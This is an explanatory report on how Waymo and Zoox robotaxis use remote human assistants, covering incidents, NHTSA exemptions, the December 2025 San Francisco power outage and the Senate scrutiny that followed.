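Before the post, Waymo had acknowledged one case of bad guidance to a car, which also involved cones. In May 2021, a car carrying passenger Joel Johnson in Arizona was due to turn right onto a street where cones blocked a lane. It stopped and requested help. Waymo later said a fleet response specialist had given "incorrect guidance", which made it hard for the car to resume its route.

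According to the BBC's *Waymo self-driving taxi confused by traffic cones flees help*, workers then removed the cones, but the car stayed still for a few minutes and drove away as the roadside crew arrived. It stopped at more cones and drove off again when the crew approached. Eventually a human driver took over. Smith told ABC 17 News that he was surprised nobody had commanded the car to stay in place. Seven months earlier, Waymo's safety paper had described agents who could direct a car to pull over and stop, so either nobody used that power in Arizona or it did not work as described.

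A more serious case occurred in San Francisco in January 2024, four months before the post. According to Waymo's crash report to NHTSA (2024), a driverless car was waiting at an intersection when it "started to proceed forward while facing a red traffic light". It detected a moped coming from the side and braked. The moped's rider also braked, fell on the wet road and slid to a stop in front of the car, without touching it. Waymo reported no injuries. It filed the report because a passenger in the car said the moped might have been damaged.

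The report confirms that the car entered the intersection on red but does not mention a remote agent. Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, writes that the car moved "due to an incorrect command from a remote operator", and cites a Forbes article as making this clear. Waymo itself therefore reported the car's movements, but the account of the agent's role comes from the press.

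Missy Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser, has described what may be the same event. According to a summary of her account in Axios' *Future of Mobility*, a Waymo operator told a car to turn left when the light looked yellow on the video feed but had already turned red. Waymo's report mentions no left turn, so these could be two incidents. Cummings used hers to illustrate latency. A traffic light can change while video travels to an agent and the reply travels back, so remote agents are poorly placed to answer questions about one. In 2020, Waymo had said that its cars did not need help with anything latency-sensitive.

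If Koopman is right about the cause of the San Francisco incident, the ADS's independent checks did not stop the car from entering the intersection on a red light after the agent mistakenly told it to proceed. The ADS was still monitoring the road and braked when it detected the moped, but the car had already begun to move, and braking did not keep the rider from falling.

In its May post, Waymo did not mention the red-light incident, the Arizona incident, or the investigation NHTSA had opened into the company eight days earlier. Nor did it explain what happens when an agent's answer is wrong. NHTSA's summary of the investigation, *ODI Resume* (2024), counts 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes, and refers to possible violations of traffic law by the automated driving system. The dates alone don't show that the investigation prompted the post.

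Koopman argues that when a car follows bad advice, the computer is at fault "for accepting bad advice" and the manufacturer should be held responsible. Waymo's description of an ADS that evaluates every input and is always in control supports this conclusion. But after the Arizona incident, the company had publicly attributed the problem to the specialist's guidance, without explaining why the car had followed it.

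## Zoox's TeleGuidance tacticians

Zoox, which started in 2014, calls its remote agents TeleGuidance tacticians. Zoox says its robotaxi will not act on an agent's guidance if that guidance is out of date and conflicts with reality. This is a stronger claim than Waymo's earlier statement, in 2024, that its driving software evaluates whatever a remote agent suggests. Zoox designs its own vehicle, an electric carriage with two rows of seats that face each other. Failed remote help is a bigger problem for Zoox because the vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody can get in and drive it away.

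### From "control" to "guidance"

Zoox once called its tacticians "TeleOps Tacticians". An undated job advert sought one to help develop, test and operate the company's "remote monitoring and control system". TeleOps is short for teleoperations, the term Axios used in 2018 when it named Zoox among the companies planning to use remote staff. Neither source establishes that these staff could steer the cars. The duties in the advert are mostly monitoring cars, collecting data and helping engineers improve the interface, and a "control system" could be anything from a steering wheel to a button that approves a lane change.

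In adverts for software engineers, which are probably later, Zoox calls the system TeleGuidance. Zoox's *Motion Planning Engineer, TeleGuidance* describes remote guidance as data from a "human sensor", which planning software uses to find a way through difficult scenes. In a similar advert, Zoox says this software runs on the vehicle. Both adverts link to "Code to Road", a Zoox video about TeleGuidance.

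Zoox also tells applicants that TeleGuidance is "an integral part of the self-driving stack", meaning the layers of software that drive the car. But in its letter of 3 March 2026 replying to Senator Markey's inquiry into remote assistance, Zoox wrote that the automated driving system (ADS) can operate fully without a connection to TeleGuidance. The two descriptions are compatible if the car needs tacticians to finish some trips but not to stay safe. The job adverts support that reading, since they present guidance as a way to "complete the mission".

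### A line around the roadworks

*Me and My RC*, an item in the NextDraft newsletter, quotes a September 2024 New York Times description of what happens when a Zoox car reaches a construction zone it has not seen before. A short alert appears in a small coloured window at the side of a technician's screen. The technician draws a line across the screen with the mouse, which sends the car a new route around the roadworks. The newsletter's writer wondered whether this meant people were "basically being driven around in remote control cars".

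The tactician's line is a path suggestion, which SAE International counts as remote assistance. Zoox told Markey that a tactician might suggest "a path for the robotaxi to follow", and that the ADS then uses this input to decide what to do. The ADS determines "whether and how" to carry out any guidance, so it controls the speed, timing and steering, and can decline the suggestion. The newspaper's word "route" is slightly misleading, because the line leads through the immediate scene and does not choose streets.

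According to the letter, the tool shows tacticians what the ADS sees and hears and the actions it intends to take. A tactician can therefore check the car's plan before drawing a line, and may find that the plan needs only approval.

The phrase "human sensor" suggests that the software might treat the line as evidence rather than an order. Software that combines several sensors can discount a camera dazzled by the sun if the radar contradicts it, and could likewise discount a tactician's line if the lidar detected a trench across it. But the car sends a request because its other sensors have not settled the matter, so the tactician's line will often be the best evidence it has. Zoox does not explain in the adverts or the letter how much weight the software gives the line.

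### A car nobody can get in and drive

When a Waymo car is stuck, a member of its roadside crew can drive it manually. Zoox's chief executive, Aicha Evans, said at a conference in July 2024 that a stuck Zoox car would need a tow if remote assistance failed. She called this "the worst case scenario", according to Fortune (2024), which described the car's design as a big gamble. GM had already shelved the Origin, Cruise's own purpose-built robotaxi, and GM's chief executive said the company "thought it was better to get rid of that risk".

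A stuck car may block a lane, with passengers inside, until a tow truck arrives. Tacticians are Zoox's quickest way to prevent that. The risk also gives Zoox a practical reason to want its software to accept a tactician's workable suggestion, which conflicts with the caution the company described to Markey.

The missing controls also brought Zoox into a dispute with NHTSA. Zoox had certified that its car met federal safety standards, but NHTSA held that those standards require hand and foot controls, windscreen wipers and mirrors. Zoox disagreed but applied for an exemption to settle the matter. In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), Zoox lists "teleguidance" among its daily operations and promises that the cars will stay "in our direct control at all times". In context, this means that Zoox would keep ownership of the cars and could withdraw them whenever it needed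 to, not that anyone steers them from a distance.

NHTSA (2025) granted the exemption on 4 August 2025 for free demonstration rides on approved roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph. It permitted remote assistance by trained Zoox employees, a stricter rule than Cruise had followed, since Cruise used contractors. It also permitted remote driving, which Zoox calls "Rovebot operation", but only to recover or reposition a car or for other short field operations. NHTSA used SAE's definition of remote driving, so a person outside a Zoox car can drive it over short distances, and by August 2025 a tow was no longer the only remedy when remote assistance failed.

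That person is probably not a tactician. NHTSA also required Zoox to keep field staff ready to travel to any car, with a means of taking control of it under the Rovebot clause. This suggests a worker who stands near the car with some kind of controller, like the driver with the key fob in SAE's example. If so, Zoox was accurate when it told Markey that tacticians "do not remotely operate or 'tele-drive'" its robotaxis. Markey had asked only whether remote assistance operators ever drive, so leaving Rovebot out of the letter did not make the answer false, but a reader could easily conclude that nobody at Zoox drives remotely.

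The public version of the exemption omits the detailed limits on remote operation because Zoox claimed them as confidential. No top speed appears for Rovebot, whereas Waymo has disclosed a top speed of 2 mph and Tesla one of 10 mph for their own ways of moving a car remotely.

### Monitoring the fleet without being "in the loop"

Zoox wrote to Markey that TeleGuidance "monitors the robotaxis in our fleet". It added in the next sentence that tacticians are not "in the loop" until they receive a request from the ADS. It also referred him to three public explanations of the tacticians' work: the "Code to Road" video, a 2024 report on operational safety and a journal post titled "Humans in the loop".

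Engineers often distinguish between a person in the loop, whose input a system needs before it acts, and a person on the loop, who watches and can intervene. Zoox's two sentences are consistent if tacticians are on the loop most of the time and enter it when a car requests help, or if "monitors" means only that staff watch a display of the cars' locations and any faults. The difference matters when a car is in trouble but has not requested help, because only someone who is watching the road scene and has a command to use could intervene.

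NHTSA's exemption gives more detail than the letter. According to the exemption, Zoox said that tacticians "will monitor the operation to ensure passenger and vehicle safety". The exemption also forbids Zoox to operate the cars unless a trained remote assistant is on duty and at all times "attentive and prepared to initiate each Vehicle to stop, remain stopped, or pull over". None of these actions depends on a request from the car. Zoox told Markey that it operates under the exemption, so this duty applied when it described its tacticians as outside the loop.

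Zoox told police in Texas about a similar power. Its test vehicles there are Toyota Highlanders with a safety operator on board. According to Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), remote operators can monitor the vehicle and talk to the person inside. If that person is incapacitated, the remote operators deal with the emergency crews instead and can make the vehicle pull over. Because the software may still be driving well during a medical emergency, a person has to decide to stop the vehicle. Police can also phone the remote operators to confirm that the vehicle has stopped and is no longer in autonomous mode.

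Test vehicles are not robotaxis, and the Texas plan alone would not establish what tacticians can do with a car that has nobody at the wheel. NHTSA's condition does, because it covers the robotaxi itself. In a separate plan for that vehicle, Zoox (2025) tells emergency crews that they can speak to a "remote operator" through an audio system on the doors. The company's terms vary with its readers:

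| Document | Term for the remote agent | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Zoox's undated job advert | TeleOps tactician | Helps operate a "remote monitoring and control system" |
| NHTSA's exemption, August 2025 | Remote assistant | Monitors; must be ready to make a car stop, stay stopped or pull over |
| Zoox's Texas plan, August 2025 | Remote operator | Monitors; can have a test vehicle pull over |
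| Zoox's robotaxi plan, September 2025 | Remote operator | Talks to emergency crews through the car |
| Zoox's letter to Markey, March 2026 | TeleGuidance tactician | Monitors; assesses scenes and suggests paths on request |

It is unclear whether the ADS can refuse an order to stop. Zoox told Markey that the ADS decides whether to execute "any guidance". If this includes orders to stop, a tactician who notices a danger that the software has missed must rely on the same software to accept the order. Otherwise, tacticians can overrule the ADS, but only by stopping the car. NHTSA's condition would have little point if the car could ignore the order, so the exemption suggests that stops are treated differently from paths. Zoox's general statement that the ADS "remains in control" obscures this difference.

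In the exemption, NHTSA required that "the ADS or remote assistant" be able to sound a horn at all times. SAE counts using the horn as part of the driving task, so a tactician who sounded it to warn a cyclist would be doing a small amount of remote driving. Zoox could avoid this problem by leaving the horn to the ADS, but the example shows how hard it is to keep the role of someone who watches a car, and can act on what they see, entirely within SAE's definition of remote assistance.

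### Guidance that arrives too late

In its answer to Markey's question about latency, Zoox wrote that tacticians need not respond in real time to avoid a collision, because the ADS has final control over the car's trajectory. It added that if a tactician has been working from stale video or audio, the car will not follow guidance that "conflicts with reality" or would be unsafe.

This promise covers every case, so it is a stronger claim than saying that the ADS can reject advice. Zoox supplied no test results with it. The letter contains no example of a car rejecting a tactician's path, no count of rejections and no description of the check that would catch an outdated path. Zoox wrote that it had "validated" the ADS for all key functions of the driving task, but did not explain how or say whether the tests included wrong guidance.

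As with Waymo's cars, obstacles are the easy case. If a pedestrian steps onto the path a tactician has given the car before it moves, the ADS has a good chance of detecting the pedestrian and waiting. But a tactician might send the car forward because a worker is holding up a "slow" sign, and the worker might turn the sign to "stop" a moment later. If the car requested help because it could not read the sign, it cannot reliably detect that the tactician's instruction is out of date.

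The letter includes no latency figure, but Zoox's staff told Senator Edward J. Markey's office on 29 March that the worst case is 333 milliseconds. In that time, a car travels about 12 feet at 25 mph and about 22 feet at 45 mph. The office thought this delay might be too long for useful guidance in a dangerous situation. It also exceeds the 300-millisecond threshold above which the office considers remote driving dangerous. That would be a reason not to drive a Zoox car from an operations centre, but it would not apply to a field worker who can see the car directly.

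For path suggestions, the tactician's thinking time probably matters more than network latency. If the tactician takes ten seconds to study a scene and draw a line, a pedestrian walking at 3 mph covers 44 feet before the line is finished. Halving the latency would hardly change that. Zoox is right that its design makes latency less critical than in remote driving, but only if the ADS detects what has changed since the tactician looked.

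All seven companies gave the assurance in some form. Markey's office doubted it, citing the Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. That incident is good evidence that a car designed to reject bad advice may still follow it, but only indirect evidence about Zoox, whose software is different and might check advice more or less thoroughly.

### What NHTSA required and what it did not test

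Every company declined to tell Markey how often its remote staff intervene, but NHTSA should know how often Zoox's do. The 2025 exemption required Zoox to report every "unplanned input" each month, along with the miles each car had driven. NHTSA defined the term to include any confirmation, assistance or guidance from a remote assistant that Zoox had not planned before the trip. Dividing the number of inputs by the total miles gives the rate of human input per mile, which is more useful than Cruise's figure for sessions started, because many of Cruise's sessions ended before anyone looked.

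NHTSA also wanted to know when remote help failed or was slow. It required Zoox to notify it whenever a car was stopped in a traffic lane for more than two minutes and could not proceed without outside assistance, and to report any loss of connection longer than 15 seconds. The letter to Markey mentions the exemption's reporting requirements but gives none of the reported figures.

In the summer of 2026, NHTSA (2026) granted Zoox a broader exemption, which allows commercial service from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 under operating conditions that the agency can revise as the technology matures. Zoox had explained in its application that the car has no brake pedal because it is "designed never to be operated by a human driver", according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026). Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 cars in each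 of the two years, and all its remote operators must be in the United States, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026). The location rule required no change from Zoox, which had told Markey in March that all its tacticians worked in the country.

Zoox says its car can drive and pull over safely without a connection to TeleGuidance, but the company must still have trained remote assistants (its tacticians) available at all times, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*. NHTSA can also order the whole fleet to stop operating if the agency identifies an imminent safety risk.

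The exemption does not confirm that the ADS can reject bad guidance, because NHTSA was deciding whether a car without mirrors and pedals could be as safe as one with them. NHTSA wrote in its decision that "there are no performance requirements" for an ADS that replaces a human driver, and that it had no authority to demand a higher level of safety from such a system when deciding on an exemption. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes the passage and concludes that the agency had to judge the vehicle narrowly and could not assess the overall safety of the self-driving technology.

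The judgement about the driving system was left largely to Zoox. When the company began charging passengers in Las Vegas in August 2026, it published its method for deciding that the robotaxi was ready, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). Zoox (2026) describes this safety case as an assessment of how "hardware, software, and operations integrate and interact". Including operations is sensible because the service depends on people as well as software, and it means that Zoox's safety argument does not rest on the ADS alone.

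Zoox had 105 cars in July 2026, and the exemption allows 5,000 over two years, about 48 times as many. If each car still needed help as often, the number of tacticians on duty would have to grow by about the same factor. Zoox told Markey that it monitors tacticians' workload in real time and can transfer sessions between its centres, bring in more staff or make fewer robotaxis available. These measures suit a gradual rise in demand, but they would help less if many cars already on the road requested help at once.

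### Two recalls and a gap in the crash reports

Neither of two recent Zoox recalls is evidence of a mistake by a tactician. In the chronology for a 2025 recall, Zoox says that a test vehicle with a safety driver braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it in Las Vegas in April 2024, and a motorcycle ran into the back of it. A similar collision happened in San Francisco four days later. Hard braking happens too quickly for a remote agent to cause or prevent it by answering a question.

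The July 2026 recall is more relevant to the tacticians' role. Claims Journal reported that Zoox updated the software of all 105 cars because they might not detect heavy smoke, particularly at active emergencies. The recall followed a letter in which NHTSA told the industry to stop driverless cars from interfering with emergency crews. A car that does not detect smoke would not request help with it, so a tactician who waits for requests would never learn of the problem. Yet the 2025 exemption, still in force that July, barred the cars from operating in heavy smoke. When the software missed the smoke, compliance depended on a person noticing it and ordering the car to stop.

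Markey also asked each company for a list of crashes and near misses in which remote assistance played a part. Zoox did not provide one. It pointed out that it does not ask NHTSA to keep the descriptions in its crash reports confidential, and wrote that these would include any role TeleGuidance had played. This is more open than withholding the descriptions, but the reports cover only events that Zoox must report as crashes. They would not include a case where a car followed a tactician's wrong answer past a school bus without hitting anything.

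## The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 and Waymo's confirmation requests

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left traffic signals dark across the city. Hundreds of Waymo cars were on the road, and some stopped at junctions to wait for a remote agent to confirm they could cross. Crash reports contain little information about that evening because the problems came from stopped cars.

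Waymo (2026) gave its most detailed account on 30 January, in a filing that answered questions from the California Public Utilities Commission. It counted 829 cars that had operated in the affected area for at least part of the time between noon and 11 pm. The city replied two weeks later in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also speaks for the police, fire and emergency departments and draws on their dispatch records. Together the two filings give this timeline:

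| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | First traffic signals go dark | Waymo |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it | SFMTA |
| 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual number | Waymo |
| 5:28 pm | City staff phone Waymo about a car blocking an ambulance | SFMTA |
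| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service | Waymo |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives the most reports of stuck cars | SFMTA |

Waymo wrote that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. The car at the substation was a problem for the firefighters, but the city did not explain why it had stopped, so the stop may have been unrelated to a signal.

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came after Waymo had suspended service. A suspension only ends new rides, so the cars still had to cross dark junctions to reach a depot or find somewhere to park, and each crossing could produce another confirmation request.

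### One request at a dark junction

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to do. Without an agent's help, the car can stop at the line, let vehicles that arrived earlier go first, and cross when its turn comes.

As an extra step in some cases, the ADS sends a confirmation request, and an agent has to verify that it is "safe and appropriate to proceed". Waymo says that the cars "wait until their requests are addressed" and that this usually happens promptly. The ADS is still meant to do the driving, as with Waymo's other requests.

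Waymo has not explained why a car crosses some junctions alone but sends a request at others. Its lawyer Jack Stoddard told a commission hearing on 9 January that the company had designed the procedure "with a bias towards" requesting confirmation, according to the transcript, CPUC's *Prehearing Conference* (2026). Such a bias is sensible because a working light can look dark to a camera, and police officers were directing traffic by hand at some junctions that evening. An agent watching the video might recognise either situation. A short wait is also much better than driving into crossing traffic, which a car could do if it mistook a red light for a dead one.

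### How requests become a queue

The procedure works as long as agents can answer requests at least as fast as they arrive. Suppose 20 agents are on duty and each request takes 30 seconds, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If the fleet sends 30 a minute, most cars get an answer almost at once. If a power cut raises that to 50, the queue grows by ten cars every minute. After eight minutes, 80 cars are waiting, and a car joining the queue will wait two minutes for an agent. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the wait is seven and a half minutes.

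Growth in requests eventually slows because a waiting car cannot reach another junction and send another request. But by then the car is holding up the traffic behind it, which may include other Waymo cars.

Waymo did not publish the number of requests or the waiting times. The nearest measure in its filing is a count of 1,593 "stoppage events", which the commission defines as stops of 120 seconds or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside assistance. That is almost two for each of the 829 cars, and the stops lasted at least 53 hours in total. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary by the county transportation authority, both incorrectly give the number of stalled robotaxis as more than 1,500, which is the number of stops.

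The count leaves out every wait shorter than two minutes and includes some stops unrelated to dark signals, such as cars caught in a jam. Waymo added in a footnote that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain that the car needed the help it received.

More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on "fully autonomously". This group would include cars that had remote help, such as one that waited five minutes for an agent's confirmation and then crossed by itself. People had to move the rest. Waymo told KQED of 62 manual retrievals by its roadside crews or tow trucks, and two cases in which first responders moved a car. SFMTA found at least four cases involving first responders in the city's records.

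The public figures do not fully explain the backlog. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. If they had sent one-minute requests at 7,000 of them over three hours, an average of about 39 agents would have been busy. KQED reported in March that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. So either far fewer than 70 agents were free for San Francisco, or the requests took longer or arrived closer together than this estimate assumes. The gridlock may also have produced more requests. Waymo has not disclosed how many agents were on duty that evening.

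### The blog post and the filing

Waymo had published its first account within days of the power cut. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) is a blog post that blames the city's gridlock mainly on the scale of the outage, and acknowledges that slow responses to the cars' requests contributed to congestion. It agrees with the filing on the basic cause but differs in what it discloses:

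| Subject | Blog post, December 2025 | Filing, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Why cars sent requests | To make "the safest choice", under protocols from early deployment | To verify that crossing was safe and appropriate |
| Who answered | Not stated | Remote assistance agents |
| What a car did meanwhile | Not stated | Waited for the request to be addressed |
| Dark signals crossed | More than 7,000 | No figure |
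| Requests sent | A "concentrated spike"; no figure | Well above the usual volume; no figure |
| Waiting times | "Response delays"; no figure | Longer than usual; no figure |
| Stops of two minutes or more | No figure | 1,593 |
| Software changes | Updates under way to give cars information about outages | A system in place for marking a blacked-out region |
| Changes in operations | Better emergency protocols and updated first-responder training | An automatic alert for sudden rises in requests |
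| Extra agents | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Waymo wrote in the post that a car may request "a confirmation check" and that these requests created a backlog. The post's largest omission is that human agents had to answer them. The post also leaves out the term "fleet response", which Waymo had explained at length on the same blog in 2024. A passenger could read the post and believe that a computer system had been overloaded.

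Waymo did not separate the 7,000 signals into those its cars crossed alone and those they crossed after an agent's confirmation, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the ADS handles dark junctions without help.

At the January hearing, Judge Robert Mason asked Stoddard whether even the total number of stops was confidential, and Stoddard said it was a trade secret. He argued that anyone who combined it with a map of the dark traffic signals could work out how heavily Waymo uses its fleet. Three weeks later Waymo disclosed the number voluntarily but reserved the right to withhold similar figures in future.

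Waymo described a team of incident managers who work around the clock, backed by more than 100 specialists. They coordinate the company's response to a crisis, and nothing in the filing suggests that they answer requests from cars. At a Board of Supervisors hearing on 2 March, Waymo's Sam Cooper said the company had improved its ability to add staff during major incidents, but he could not give a number, according to KQED. His colleague Chinmay Jain said Waymo could add agents to match demand, and that the location of some of them in the Philippines "had no implications" for the outage. Jain is probably right about the location, since distance adds a fraction of a second and these delays lasted minutes. His claim about staffing is harder to accept, because signals had been dark for five hours before the surge and the agents still fell behind.

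The software change may matter more. Jain told the supervisors that Waymo can now notify its whole fleet of a regionwide outage, so cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). Agents no longer have to confirm the outage at every junction, which removes much of the queue. But the change also removes a check that Waymo had introduced out of caution, and the company has published no results on how safely its cars cross dark junctions without it.

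### Safe without an answer, but unable to move on

Waymo had said since 2020 that its cars do not need remote assistance for anything safety-critical. The power cut does not disprove this. On 20 December, the cars depended on agents to keep moving, so a car that got no answer stayed where it was. If they had depended on agents for safety, a car that got no answer might have done something dangerous, such as driving into crossing traffic. Neither Waymo's filing nor the city's describes a collision caused by a missing answer.

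The second kind of dependence is still real. Waymo later told Senator Markey that the ADS resolves most requests before an agent answers, but that did little for a car that had to wait for confirmation. The cars' ability to reject an agent's advice did not matter here either, because they were not getting enough answers.

Waymo's footnote about unnecessary help has some merit, because many of the cars probably could have crossed safely without an agent. Waymo based its later software change on the same assumption. But it had programmed the cars to wait after sending a request, so in practice they needed an answer whether or not the ADS could have crossed on its own.

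Passengers in a stationary car may be safe, but the car can still endanger other people by blocking their way. According to SFMTA, an ambulance dispatched at 5:14 pm arrived 40 minutes late because a disabled Waymo car was in its way. Stuck Waymo cars also blocked public transport vehicles in seven reported incidents, one of which lasted 41 minutes.

The city's other means of clearing a car, Waymo's hotline for first responders, failed at the same time. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, Waymo said the surge in confirmation requests had slowed both the hotline and its answers to those requests. A similar but smaller failure occurred in June 2025, when dispatchers called five times without getting an effective response and the mayor had to text the company.

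*Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* quotes Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, saying the point of remote operations is "for humans to be there" when the system does not respond as it should. At the January hearing, Mark Gruberg of the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance doubted that any company could employ enough remote staff for an unexpected disaster such as a major earthquake. Waymo's fix partly addresses his concern because it reduces the need for agents, but it applies only to dark signals. After an earthquake, cars might also meet rubble, broken water mains and closed streets, and information about the power outage would not help them get past these obstacles.

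Judge Mason also asked the other companies about the outage. Zoox's lawyer said the company had not had enough time to prepare an answer about its test vehicles. Tesla replied that its cars had run without interruption, but these had human drivers on board who did not need to request confirmation.

### The response of the city and the commission

In its January filing, Waymo told the commission that the outage raised no safety or reliability issues that the new rules should address. It said the ADS had recognised dead signals correctly in the vast majority of cases. In March, Cooper was more apologetic and told the supervisors that Waymo "takes full responsibility for the communication gaps" on the evening of the outage.

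The city did not try to establish exactly how much harm the cars had caused. SFMTA warned that its staff keep records to run services, not to evaluate robotaxis, and that it is hard to separate the effects of stalled cars from those of the power cut. It asked the commission to require emergency plans that grow with each company's fleet, and to make the length and location of stops public. The supervisors also wanted stronger plans. Waymo would not tell them how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

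The commission has treated the outage mainly as a passenger safety issue. In May, while reviewing Waymo's plan to expand across California, its staff asked the company how it protects riders during major disruptions. They approved the expansion on 14 August in CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). San Diego's public transport operator had objected, citing the December outage as a sign that Waymo cars might block its trolley tracks. The staff ruled the objection out of scope because the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether driverless cars can operate safely on public roads.

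*Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a commissioner's proposal for the first set of new rules, lists nine findings of fact, none of which concerns the outage or remote assistance. The commission has therefore not ruled on whether Waymo's explanation of why its cars stopped is right.

San Francisco has kept pressing for rules on emergencies. In July 2026, after gridlock involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July, Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state for standards covering driverless cars during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, Waymo agreed to pause its San Francisco service ahead of forecast heavy rain and unusually high tides (St. Clair, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*, 2026).

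## Waymo's Senate testimony and letter of February 2026

Waymo's remote agents became a national political issue about six weeks after the San Francisco power cut. On 4 February 2026, the company's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told the Senate Commerce Committee that some of them worked in the Philippines. On 17 February, Waymo sent Senator Markey a ten-page letter with its most detailed account of the agents so far. In it, the company denied that anyone drives its cars remotely but described a tool that lets an agent move a stopped car.

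### The hearing

The committee was considering a national self-driving car law, which Waymo wanted. In *Written Testimony*, Peña (2026) stressed "the critical role of federal leadership". According to the transcript *Tesla and Waymo execs testify before Senate panel* (2026), he told the senators in his opening statement that Waymo's trips were fully autonomous, meaning that "no human is behind the wheel", and did not mention remote agents.

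Senator Andy Kim asked how Waymo kept outsiders from taking control of its cars. Peña replied that safety-critical systems are closed to external connections, so nobody can "hack into it, connect to it and drive it remotely". He was talking about intruders, but a listener could easily have concluded that Waymo itself had no remote means of moving a car, although the company disclosed one thirteen days later.

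Markey had sent his questions to seven companies the day before the hearing. At the hearing, he said that a Waymo car that cannot handle a situation "phones a human friend for help", a comparison Waymo had used in 2024. Peña answered that agents "provide guidance" but that the vehicle is "always in charge of the dynamic driving task", according to SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns*. Under further questioning, he confirmed that some agents worked in the Philippines. Koopman complains in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that Peña dodged the question of how many.

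"Having people overseas influencing American vehicles is a safety issue," Markey said. According to the Daily Dot, he warned that the agents' information could be out of date, that using them could create cybersecurity weaknesses, and that nobody knew whether they had US driving licences. The Blaze's *In Senate hot seat, Waymo denies overseas 'response agents'* also quotes his complaint about jobs that "just go completely overseas". These objections were mostly about where the agents were and who they were, and less about what they could make a car do, although an agent's wrong answer can do as much harm whether the agent is in Arizona or the Philippines.

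The next day Markey posted a video of the exchange and wrote, "This should scare us all. It must end", as quoted in Finviz's *Senator Ed Markey Warns Waymo Is Using People 8000 Miles Away* (2026). The testimony went viral, as Hawkins (2026) reported in *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral*. The Daily Dot wrote that Peña had denied remote driving "most of the time", but the answers that SecureWorld and Koopman quote do not include that qualification.

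According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Commerce Holds Long-Awaited AV Hearing*, both Democrats and Republicans wanted reassurance about jobs and cybersecurity. On 16 February Buddy Carter, a Republican member of the House, asked the Transportation Secretary to investigate foreign-based agents. Carter (2026) wrote that people who might not understand English or American road signs could be influencing cars or directly controlling them. Peña had not said that agents directly controlled cars or might not understand English, and the one crash Carter cited involved a human lorry driver.

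Senators also sent the witnesses written questions. Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who testified alongside Peña, published his answers on 27 February. Peña's answers do not appear to be public.

### What Markey asked and what he got

Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of global operations, signed the letter of 17 February. He answered some of the questions that Markey (2026) had put to the company in full and others only in part:

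| What Markey asked for | What Waymo supplied |
|---|---|
| How often cars request help, per mile or per trip | No figure; the rate per mile has fallen "materially" |
| Share of sessions in which a person changed the car's plan | No figure; the ADS resolves most requests before an answer arrives |
| Number of agents at each centre | About 70 on duty worldwide, with about half of all agents in the US |
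| Average and worst-case time from request to human response | An average of "a matter of seconds"; no worst case |
| Crashes and near misses in which agents played a part | Withheld |
| Internal policies and the ratio of agents to cars | Withheld |

Waymo classed the withheld items as confidential business information that would help its competitors. The claim looks weakest for the ratio of agents to cars, because the letter includes figures of just over 3,000 cars and about 70 agents on duty, an average of about one agent for every 43 cars. Waymo may have meant the ratios it plans for at busy times, which could be different.

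The figure of 70 also understates how many people do the job. Keeping 70 posts filled around the clock takes roughly 300 full-time workers.

### Help only on request

McNamara's central claim is that agents advise a car only when its automated driving system sends a request. He wrote that they do not watch cars in case something goes wrong. Waymo's system matches each request with an available agent certified for that kind of task, who then returns to a shared pool. Tasks range from checking whether the cabin is empty or clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle.

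McNamara, a former naval pilot, rejected Markey's comparison of agents to aircraft dispatchers, because a dispatcher follows a flight from start to finish. A Waymo agent does watch much less, but can also suggest where a car should go in the next 30 feet, which no dispatcher does for an aircraft in flight. Aurora's Interiano, by contrast, told Markey that the company's specialists advise lorries much as a dispatcher advises human drivers.

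As McNamara describes Waymo's system, nobody watches for a car that misreads a scene with full confidence and so doesn't request help. Zoox's tacticians, by contrast, must be attentive and ready to stop a car.

Waymo has elsewhere described two powers that don't fit the phrase "only when requested": ordering a car to pull over because of a distant road closure, and notifying the whole fleet of a power cut. McNamara was describing remote assistance agents, so his account may still be accurate if other staff now send such instructions.

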